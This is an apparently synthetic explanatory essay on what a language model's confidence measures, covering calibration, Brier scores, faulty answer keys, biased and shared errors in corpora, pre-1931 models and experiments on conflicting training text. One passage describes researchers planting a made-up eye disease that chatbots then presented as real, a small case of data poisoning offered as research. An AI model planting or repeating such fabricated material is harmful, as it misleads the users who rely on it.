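# Can a model's confidence mean anything if its training corpus may be systematically wrong?

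## Confidence, calibration and the ways a training corpus can be wrong

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It writes by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities. Developers first train the program on a corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and other writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which developers then train to follow instructions.

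Pretraining does not check the text against the facts. It lowers cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over the corpus, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose that 70% of the passages on a composer's birth give the year as 1712 and 30% give 1713. If the model puts probability q on 1712, its loss on these passages is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. That 70% is the share of passages that give 1712, and the composer may have been born in 1713 or in neither year.

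Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general version of the argument. They consider multiplying the probability of every text the model rates above some threshold by a common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. If a factor other than one would lower the loss, training has not reached a minimum. At a minimum, therefore, the share of corpus text above the threshold equals the share of the model's own output above it. This agreement is with the corpus, which may be wrong, and agreement at a single threshold is weaker than agreement at every level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues accept that a real corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths", but their theorems assume an error-free one. They describe the copying of errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and do not analyze it formally.

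### Two places to find a model's confidence

Confidence here means the probability a model gives to a claim. Someone with access to the model's internals can calculate it from the output probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of the claim's tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Anyone else has to ask the model, which will write something like "80%" or "fairly sure".

The model generates that written number as tokens, by the same process as the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) concludes that models pick up from text the ways in which writers sound sure or unsure, without learning how accurate such statements tend to be. This fits pretraining better than later training, where developers can score the stated numbers against a set of reference answers, though those answers need a source too. In *Calibration as a First-Class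 Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse. The comparisons that *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews disagree about which is better.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. For every level of confidence p,

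P(claim right | confidence = p) = p.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true. The idea is older than language models and comes largely from weather forecasting. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes the standard check, which takes all the days on which the forecast chance of rain was close to some value, finds the proportion on which it rained, and plots that proportion against the forecast. Machine-learning researchers call the plot a reliability diagram. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. Expected calibration error summarizes the diagram as one number, the average gap between confidence and frequency, with each group of forecasts weighted by its size.

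*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early table of this kind, covering 85 rain forecasts. Rain became more frequent as the forecast probability rose, but it rained only half the time when the forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more.

Calibration is different from accuracy, and it is easy to achieve. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell them apart. In its modern form it is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. Brier worked through forecasts for ten occasions, on three of which it rained. A constant forecast of 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The actual forecasts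 scored about 0.095, because they were higher before rain and lower before dry weather. (Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his figures are twice as large, 0.42 and 0.19.) Bluffing doesn't improve the expected score, since a forecaster whose real probability is 70% does best by reporting 70%.

Both measures require judging whether each claim is true. A rain forecast can be checked against the weather, but a language model's claims are usually checked against an answer key, which people write from much the same literature that the model was trained on.

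### A thousand claims and a faulty key

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 claims, and the developers check them against an answer key drawn from the model's own training corpus. According to the key, 900 are true, so the model is perfectly calibrated by every test in the last few paragraphs. But 150 of those 900 claims are false, because the key repeats the corpus's errors, and 20 of the 100 claims marked wrong are true.

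| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key marks right | 750 | 150 | 900 |
| Key marks wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

So 770 of the claims are true, and the model is overconfident by 13 percentage points. Its Brier score is 0.09 measured against the key and about 0.19 measured against the facts. The model is calibrated to the corpus but not to the truth, because its confidence matches how often the training text, or a key drawn from it, supports a claim, rather than how often such claims are true.

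The key is wrong about 170 claims, but the gap is 13 points rather than 17 because the 20 truths it rejects offset 20 of the 150 falsehoods it accepts. The gap comes from the imbalance between the two kinds of error. If the key had made 85 mistakes in each direction, it would have been just as unreliable, but the model would have been calibrated to both the key and the truth.

Adjusting a model to fit the key can make its calibration worse. A second model that gave the same claims 77% would be right about its own reliability, but it would look 13 points underconfident when scored against the key. A developer who raised its confidence to 90% to fit the key would make it overconfident. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, find that recalibrating a predictor to match human annotators' labels can likewise worsen its calibration to the true labels.

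Real answer keys are faulty enough for this to matter. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts review Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of 2,500 very hard questions. They passed only 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. With the repairs, the measured calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 45 to 36 on a 100-point scale, and from 63 to 28 on the items with a corrected question or answer. Some of that improvement comes from clearer questions, so the figures do not isolate the effect of errors in the answer key, but a good part of the apparent overconfidence came from faults in the test.

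In that case the bad key made a model look worse than it was. The thousand claims show the opposite, which is harder to catch. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, took 100 trivia questions and checked by hand every answer the key had marked wrong. After this check, and with one disputed question dropped, one model's accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 and another's from 0.88 to 0.919. A check like this can find the 20 true claims among the rejected, but it cannot find the 150 false claims among the accepted, because it covers only answers the key marked wrong.

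### Four kinds of error

How much a wrong corpus matters depends on how it came to be wrong.

Some errors are random slips, such as a mistyped digit or a misread line. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models on statistics exams, found two wrong answers in the key to a 28-question high-school exam, one of which swapped two sampling methods. These errors show no sign of a pattern, though two are too few to rule one out.

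Other errors depend on what the true answer is. Drug companies must report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all the trials they intend to use in seeking approval, so its files show what the journals leave out. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, used those files to trace how 105 antidepressant trials were published. The FDA had judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published all but one of the positive trials but only 25 of the others, and ten of those 25 were presented as positive after outcomes were dropped or switched. A reader of the journals would have found 62 positive results out of 77, or 81%, whereas the FDA had judged 50% of the trials positive. Positive trials also drew about three times as many citations, so a corpus of scientific writing would contain still more text in their favor.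 Reporting has since improved but still favors positive trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found that journals reported 7 of 15 negative trials of newer drugs (47%) in line with the FDA, up from 11% for older drugs, compared with all 15 positive trials of the newer drugs.

Errors can also follow a rule or reflect a belief that many writers share. A software bug can create such a rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that built an answer key from reviewers' comments on contracts by searching the metadata for a particular string. If the string was missing, the system labelled the contract compliant, whatever the reviewer had written. As a result, an AI agent lost marks for correctly flagging missing tax clauses.

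Shared beliefs can last much longer than bugs. In the early 1920s the zoologist Theophilus Painter concluded that human cells have 48 chromosomes, although he noted that the best cells showed only 46. According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, at least 40 studies confirmed his figure over the next 33 years, until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan showed in 1956 that the correct number was 46. Some researchers got 48 from their own counts rather than from a textbook. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* reports that Tao-Chiuh Hsu, in work published in 1952, counted 48 chromosomes in 91 of 124 spleen cells and 46 in only 11. A language model trained on the biology of 1955 would have put nearly all its probability on 48, and that answer would have been correct according to any answer key from the same year.

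Finally, somebody may plant an error on purpose. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and colleagues made up in early 2024. They published two blog posts and two papers, one of which stated outright that it was invented. By April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted it. Some scientists cited the papers. The chatbots may have picked up some of this by searching the web as they answered, since the interval was short for pretraining. But a training corpus is vulnerable in the same way. Four documents were enough because nobody else had written about the subject, so at first everything written about it was false.

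### Why more text cures only the slips

Suppose each source that records a fact gets it wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of five sources is then wrong less than 1% of the time, and that error rate approaches zero as more sources are added. A learner needs no special knowledge to benefit, as long as the sources are independent and each is right more often than not.

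The extra data must be further records of the same fact, though, not more facts with one record each. If a model is truly calibrated at 90% and the answer key has a 10% rate of purely random errors, the key will mark 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the model's claims right, whether there are a thousand claims or a million. Hanada and Futami make the point that, for any fixed number of annotators, a larger sample generally leaves the bias unchanged, and averaging the labels or taking a majority vote may not remove it.

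Everything on the list except the slips is systematic error, which follows a pattern and so does not cancel out as data are added. Another hundred antidepressant trials passing through the same filter would again come out about 81% positive. The forty chromosome studies raised confidence in the count of 48, but the count was still wrong. An adversary can add text as fast as anyone else. Copying adds to the problem because it makes one record look like many. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces wrong answers in the tests used for language models to older datasets, from which later ones copied them unchanged.

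More data reliably make an estimate more precise, which is a hazard when the estimate is wrong. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with the official count. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was off by 37 percentage points on average, while the smaller, with 2,700, was off by 14. If these had been simple random samples, the usual margins of error would have been about 0.6 and 2 points, so the less accurate survey would have looked more precise.

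A learner that knew how often negative trials are published as positive could correct for it, and checking a few answers against the world might expose a shared falsehood. Without such information, the truth may not be identifiable, meaning that two different truths would produce the same observations. In the example of the thousand claims, the corpus and the key would be identical whether all 900 accepted claims were true or 150 of them were false. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point about human graders. If their reliability is unknown, one label per answer is generally not enough to determine a model's true accuracy without added assumptions, or repeated or adjudicated labels.

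Two questions remain about a learner that has only its corpus. The first is whether calibration to the truth can be defined for it. Replacing "right by the key" with "true" in the formula above seems to define it, and the count of 770 stands whether or not anyone makes it. But every target the learner trained on came from the corpus, and it is not obvious that a standard absent from its training can be a goal for it rather than something it meets by accident. The second question is whether a learner that met the standard could know it. The model whose key made 85 mistakes each way was calibrated to the truth, but its record against that key was the same 900 out of 1,000.

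## What a language model's confidence measures

A base model's confidence has meaning even though every target in pretraining comes from the corpus. A short derivation from the loss function shows what the model's probabilities come to match.

### What prediction training rewards

Let p(y | x) be the share of occasions on which the corpus continues the text x with y, and let q(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to the same continuation. The expected loss after x is

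−Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x),

where the sum runs over all possible continuations. It splits into two terms:

−Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q).

The term −Σ p log p is the entropy of the corpus, which measures how much its continuations of x vary, and the model cannot change it. The term Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the corpus's. Because log t ≤ t − 1, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every continuation. So the expected loss is lowest when the model reproduces the conditional distribution of its corpus. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) also describes pretraining as minimizing the divergence between the model and its data.

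The formula does not depend on whether y is true. Suppose 70% of passages give the composer's birth year as 1712, 30% give 1713, and 1713 is correct. A model that assigns 99% to 1713 has an average loss of 3.23 on these passages, using natural logarithms, while a model that splits its probability 70 to 30 has a loss of 0.61. Training would therefore push the first model away from the correct year. In some experiments, models trained on contradictory corpora do come to favor the correct version, even though no term in the loss rewards correctness.

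The distribution depends on the prompt x. If passages that mention the parish register mostly give the date as 1713, a model can put high probability on 1713 after a prompt that mentions the register and on 1712 after other prompts. Two prompts asking for the same date can therefore produce different confidences, each calibrated to a different part of the corpus.

Real training only approximates this optimum. Kalai and colleagues note that matching the corpus exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. Their argument about rescaling probabilities above a threshold requires much less, so a model can be far from reproducing its corpus and still be calibrated to it in that limited sense.

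### From strings of words to claims

The derivation applies to strings of text, but the same claim can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and it splits its probability among them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure confidence in the meaning instead. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing, using a second language model when simple matching wasn't enough. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if, on the questions where this share is 70%, the largest group matches the reference answer 70% of the time.

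Semantic calibration is surprising in a base model because nobody trains the model for it. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss on such questions by taking some probability away from every wording of its leading answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The rest of their argument is less secure. They assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which has only been partly proved. They then argue that this improvement is easy to learn when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes anything, even if it does not know which answer is right. It needs that prediction in advance because it has to start shifting probability at the first token.

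They tested this in more than 650 experiments on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence, and those with under a billion parameters did about as well as the largest. In a further test on school mathematics, the researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen models to predict each model's own spread of answers. The models were well calibrated when the add-on learned this easily and poorly calibrated when it didn't, which happened mostly when the model reasoned at length before answering.

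That last result fits the theory's prediction that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, can break calibration. A model that has yet to work through a problem cannot predict how its answers will be distributed. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

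Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its answers earn higher scores, breaks calibration for another reason. Suppose a model's leading answer is right 70% of the time and its second choice 30%, and each correct answer earns one point. Giving the two answers in those proportions earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points per question, while always giving the leading answer earns 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model toward giving the same answer every time, with a semantic confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were often miscalibrated and typically overconfident. They also found that the base version of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a version fine-tuned on sample answers, both trained by prediction, were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference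 optimization, which teaches a model to favor the preferred answer in each of many pairs. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show the same loss of calibration after reinforcement learning.

Today's commercial models have mostly had reinforcement learning and often reason before they answer, so the theory offers no assurance about them. It does describe the model they start from, but even then its assurance depends on a condition, which matters more here than the result.

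Nakkiran and colleagues point out that they can predict whether a model is calibrated without looking at any correct answers, which should be impossible if calibration meant agreement with the facts. They can do this because they assume that the reference answers come from roughly the same distribution as the training text. People's writing mostly matches the answer key on subjects like capitals and arithmetic, so a model that matches one matches the other. The researchers would expect the prediction to fail on TruthfulQA, a test that collects common human misconceptions. They describe its questions as not "in-distribution", meaning that the answer key differs from the corpus, while the model's answers reflect the corpus.

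### Falsehoods from a corpus without errors

Calibration to the corpus also forces a model to generate falsehoods even if everything in the corpus is true, as Kalai and Vempala prove.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" proves a theorem about arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as a woman having eaten a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. The paper defines a model as calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability around z make up, on average, a fraction z of naturally occurring language. This is calibration to the corpus, and because the paper assumes a corpus without errors, it doesn't have to distinguish this from calibration to the truth.

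The proof uses facts that appear exactly once in the training corpus. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a statistical method that uses the share of these facts to estimate how much of new text will state facts missing from the corpus. If 20% of the facts in the sample appear once, about 20% of the facts in new text will be new. A model that only repeated facts from the corpus would assign 100% of its probability to facts that make up about 80% of the language, so it would not be calibrated. To be calibrated, it has to spread about 20% over statements that are not in the corpus. Some of those are true, but the model cannot distinguish them from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

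In symbols, with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, and assuming that no unseen statement is much likelier than the rest, the rate of false statements is at least

M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where M is the share of facts that appear once and n is the number of documents. With a million documents, M at 20% and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model must produce falsehoods at least 19.3% of the time. A model can escape the bound by being miscalibrated, for instance by never stating anything it hasn't seen. The bound is also weak for facts that many documents repeat. Kalai and Vempala say that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent the titles of well-cited articles, although models do.

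Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compare producing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that the error rate for producing statements is at least about twice the error rate for judging them, minus corrections for miscalibration and for the ratio of valid to invalid answers. Birthdays are a good example, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The theorems don't cover a faulty corpus, but Kalai and colleagues expect one to raise the error rate. They also observe that training after pretraining removes some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

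Hallucination can be defined as a plausible falsehood or as a statement with no basis in the training data. If all the training data are true, every falsehood lacks a basis in them, so the two definitions can be treated together. But when a model repeats an error that appears in a thousand training documents, the statement is false and has a basis in the data, so it is a hallucination only under the first definition.

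A calibrated model's confidence differs sharply between falsehoods it invents and falsehoods it copies from its corpus. If the model knows nothing about a person's birthday, it gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365, and asking again will usually produce another date. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Low confidence would have been a correct sign that these answers were unreliable. But an error that the whole corpus shares gets high probability, and asking again produces the same error.

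Meyer and colleagues observed stable errors of this sort when they tested two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on trivia questions. They drew three more answers to every question, and four of DeepSeek's nine errors recurred in all three, as did two of Claude's eight. The study did not trace these errors to the training text, and a model can also learn a wrong answer firmly from correct sources. Either way, agreement among repeated samples shows only that the model's answer is stable.

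### When the key is wrong and the model is right

The same study, an audit carried out in September 2026, shows how much a calibration score depends on the answers used to compute it. Meyer and colleagues counted agreement among repeated answers, had the models state a confidence with each answer, and asked them in a separate step how likely the answer was to be right.

Confidence stated along with the answer was a good guide to whether the answer was correct. For DeepSeek, a correct answer had a 96% chance of receiving higher confidence than an incorrect one, and for Claude the chance was 94%. Their Brier scores were 0.042 and 0.049, respectively. These figures depend on the hand check described earlier, which reversed four verdicts for DeepSeek and three for Claude, raising their measured accuracy by four and three points. Some correct answers had been marked wrong because they used a variant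 of the name in the key, as with "Hazell" and "James Hazell". In another case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct.

As Meyer and colleagues point out, a confident correct answer looks exactly like overconfidence if it is marked wrong in the answer key. A correct answer given at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum behind the Brier score if it is marked right and 0.9025 if it is marked wrong. If DeepSeek had given 95% confidence to all four of its correct answers that were marked wrong, those four errors in the key would have added about 0.036 to its average over 99 questions, nearly doubling its score. Each model made only eight or nine true errors, so a few bad entries in the key can affect its score more than all of those errors combined.

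A grader can make the same mistake on longer answers. When DeepSeek wrote 100 claims about people's lives, an automatic grader with access to Wikipedia articles marked 20 as contradicted. The researchers read all 20 and found that the articles contradicted only five. Those five had an average confidence of 83%, compared with 92% for the claims that the articles supported. The difference is small and based on very few errors.

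So a calibration score describes a model together with an answer key, as it did for the thousand claims. What it measures is

P(key marks the claim right | confidence = p).

A model's confidence also depends on how it is asked for. DeepSeek was close to calibrated when asked one way, but clearly underconfident when asked afterwards how likely its answers were to be right. It gave 78% on average, although 91% of its answers were right. Rewording the later question without changing its meaning moved the models' confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average.

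In Meyer and colleagues' audit, a person could look up Connors's titles and correct the answer key. An error shared by the key and the model is harder to notice, because their answers agree and nothing prompts anyone to check. Such errors are easier to spot in models trained only on old text, since readers today know some of what that text got wrong.

### Models that stop in 1913 and 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to then were in the public domain in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web pages, so the two models differ mainly in their training data.

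*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which is smaller than Talkie and has an earlier cutoff. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. Modern models write most of the examples used in the later training of chatbots, and their vocabulary could carry modern ideas into a model trained on old text. Luo and colleagues therefore accepted a sample answer only if its content words came from the historical passage it was based on. Talkie learned to converse partly from etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, but also from the judgments of a current Claude model, which Levine and colleagues acknowledge influenced it in anachronistic ways.

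Luo and colleagues took 2,344 historical events from Wikipedia and measured how improbable a short description of each event was under each model. For both models, improbability rose around the training cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, as one would hope, while a modern Llama model showed no such rise. Some later information still got into both models. Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and produce some information about the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a library catalog that dates every volume of a periodical by the year the series began.

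*Chronologic*, a test of how well language models represent the past, comes closest to measuring the calibration of such a model. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote its 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question names a setting, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or a theosophical magazine of 1903, and the correct answer is almost always a passage from a text of the period. For models whose probabilities they could inspect, they compared the probability of the real passage with those of several wrong or anachronistic ones and calculated a Brier score. They did not report a score for TypewriterLM.

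| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Knowledge and inference | Filling gaps in a text | Writing for a given setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 0.1574 | 44.0% | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Talkie, trained to converse | 0.1593 | 25.1% | 37.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained on old books | 0.1601 | 34.4% | 36.2% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.1607 | 38.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Talkie's modern twin | 0.1627 | 34.1% | 18.2% | 13.6% |
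| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.1628 | 37.0% | 8.6% | 9.5% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the real passage the highest probability. Talkie leads in every column, and its twin, which differs mainly in its corpus, comes near the bottom on the Brier score. But the scores differ only slightly, and part of the difference reflects style. Underwood and colleagues explain that with the longer answers, wording can decide which passage a model rates most probable. For example, after further training on 119 old books, the smaller Qwen model filled gaps four times as well as before but did slightly worse on knowledge.

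On ordinary modern tests, the order of the twins reverses: Levine and colleagues report that talkie does worse on average than its twin. Removing questions about things unknown in 1930 closes only about half the gap on tests of knowledge, and they suspect that poor scans of old pages and the mix of subjects account for some of the rest. The comparison is loose because these tests measure accuracy, not calibration, but each twin does better when the answer key resembles its training text.

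A model trained on modern text can also do well on *Chronologic*. When Underwood and colleagues let models write their answers freely, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96 out of 100 on knowledge and inference, and the conversational version of talkie scored 23. Astra's training included text about the period as well as text from it, and it can report what a writer of 1897 would have said without treating it as true. Its score is therefore little evidence of how confident it is when someone asks it a question directly. By contrast, talkie has little to draw on except what people wrote before 1931.

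### What 95% means when the era was wrong

Suppose talkie gives 95% to the statement that human cells have 48 chromosomes, the accepted count in 1930. This could be exactly right as a prediction about text, if 95% of the pre-1931 passages that complete such a sentence give 48, which anyone with a good library could check. But it is badly wrong as a probability about cells, because it leaves only 5% for the correct count, 46, and all other numbers together. A scoring rule would still give it a good score if the answer key came from 1930.

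One could interpret talkie's 95% as a track record. A historian might collect every claim to which talkie gives 95%, check them against current knowledge, and find that 85% are correct. A reader who knew nothing else about one of these claims could then give it a probability of 85%. This is calibration to the truth, and it can be defined for talkie even though talkie has only its corpus to learn from. But the 85% depends on a century of later research. If that research had supported only 60% of the claims, talkie's corpus and its 95% would have been the same. The historian's figure would also vary with the choice of claims, since more of the era's medicine than its arithmetic has been overturned. Even a high average would not identify the chromosome count as an error, because talkie gives it the same 95% as claims that the era had right.

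The example assumes that the 95% comes from the model's output probabilities. If the conversational version of talkie wrote "95%" in an answer, the number would be even harder to interpret. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that models' judgments of their own answers become less reliable when the questions differ from those they were trained on. Talkie's written number would also reflect both the habits of authors before 1931, who seldom put percentages on their beliefs, and a modern model's grading of its conversation.

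Searches up to December 2026 found no study that asked a historical model questions its era got wrong, recorded its probabilities, and scored them against both the period's answers and modern ones. Several studies come close. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) trained small models on texts that put the Earth at the center of the universe, but it counted their statements and did not measure their confidence. With 110 million parameters, the models could hardly sustain an explanation over several sentences, and geocentric statements made up only 1.9% of their outputs after training on geocentric astronomy, compared with 3.3% before. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a model trained on Classical Chinese explains Bitcoin in faultless grammar through the ritual jades of the Zhou dynasty. Its sources could not have considered Bitcoin,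 unlike the chromosome count, which period sources considered and got wrong. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's output described a second world war as unlikely, but this is a forecast and comes without a probability.

The missing experiment could be fairly simple, using two lists of questions on which writers before 1931 largely agreed. Later research would have confirmed the agreed answers on one list and overturned those on the other, and the lists would be matched for subject and for how often the texts discuss them. If talkie's confidence were equally high on both lists, it would not indicate which of the era's settled beliefs were mistaken. The log-loss argument suggests this result, at least where the texts contain no trace of the error. Lower confidence on the overturned list would be more interesting, but the researchers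 would first have to rule out leakage from later texts. Talkie's training data included enough later material for it to recognize the United Nations, so it may also have included later corrections, such as the revised chromosome count.

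## When training on conflicting text favours the correct answer

A model at its lowest loss splits its probability between rival answers in the same proportions as the corpus. If half the texts answer a question correctly and half get it wrong, the correct answer should get 50%. But real training stops short of the lowest loss, and if correct answers are easier to learn than errors, a model could put more than 50% on the truth without any evidence from outside the corpus.

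Testing this requires a way to tell which answers are correct without consulting the corpus. In mathematics, a program can calculate the correct answers.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct derivation and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, so that 6x + 15 − 4x might come out as 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, the wrong derivations for each type of problem all followed a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

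Krestnikov scored each model by the correct solution's share of the probability,

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false)),

where the sum runs over every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, an average of 12 per problem for random errors. A model that reproduces the corpus scores exactly 50%, because the corpus has one right and one wrong solution to each problem.

The usual test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, which makes the effect look larger than it is. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions are wrong, but not which of 12 possible errors goes with which problem. It assigns a probability of 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each error. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the errors together also get 50%. An experimenter can therefore raise the score just by adding more kinds of error.

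| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: comparisons won | Random errors: correct share | One false rule: correct share | One false rule: correct share, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the incorrect solutions contained random errors, the largest model assigned the correct solution a probability of 59.0%, nine points above its frequency in the corpus. The same model scored 37 points above chance on the pairwise test. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus, built with a different generator, assigned the correct solution 59.4%.

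Below 86 million parameters, the models in the table show no preference for the correct solution. Small models also assign some probability to strings that never occurred in training, so their low shares do not mean that they preferred errors. On a related corpus with no errors, where the share should have been 100%, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored 64.1% and one with 86 million scored 99.7%. On the second corpus, the preference appeared at 12 million parameters, so the size at which it begins is uncertain.

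A model calibrated to the corpus would have scored 50%, so this model's 59% is closer to the truth but less well calibrated to its training text. When Krestnikov added more random errors, so that the corpus had four wrong solutions for each correct one, the correct share was 36%. That is well above the 20% in the corpus, but most of the probability was still on wrong solutions.

### Errors that follow a rule

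The model barely discounted a consistent false rule in this way. It favored the correct solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons, and most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and a shorter string tends to have a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, it favored the correct one in 46.7% to 49.3% of comparisons. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model favored it in 72% of comparisons, and when the false rule supplied 80%, the model favored it in 90%.

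Krestnikov found much the same in ordinary prose. Krestnikov took a corpus of Wikipedia paragraphs and changed every name in half of them according to one fixed scheme, so that France became Japan and Paris became Tokyo. Models trained on this corpus favored the original paragraph over the altered one in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

A further experiment, using larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters), kept the same list of possible errors but changed how errors were chosen for the corpus. When the choice was random, the correct share was about 55%. When it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern the models could learn, the share fell to about 43%. Patterns that depended on two or three digits were harder to learn, and the share was just under 50%.

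The fall below 50% is harder to interpret than the rise above it. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the error that the pattern selected. The rest of the probability on errors was spread over other errors on the list, so the model may have been less sure of its arithmetic rather than committed to the false system. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally competent.

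The paper's first version had a more ambitious explanation, that training might favor truth because truth compresses better. A correct rule compactly describes many answers, while random errors have to be memorized one by one. If so, a more complicated false system should lose more probability. In one test, the correct answer won 47% of comparisons with one false rule and 79% with two. But its share of the probability stayed at 48%, so the apparent gain came from splitting the errors. In another test, the false rule added a constant to a product, and Krestnikov increased the number of possible constants from 1 to 64. The correct answer's share rose from 56% to 72% when he counted only the error in the corpus, but fell from 56% to 51% when he counted all the possible errors.

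Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that more complicated falsehoods lose more. He also withdrew the claims that models of every size favour correct answers over random errors and that consistent errors do worse than chance.

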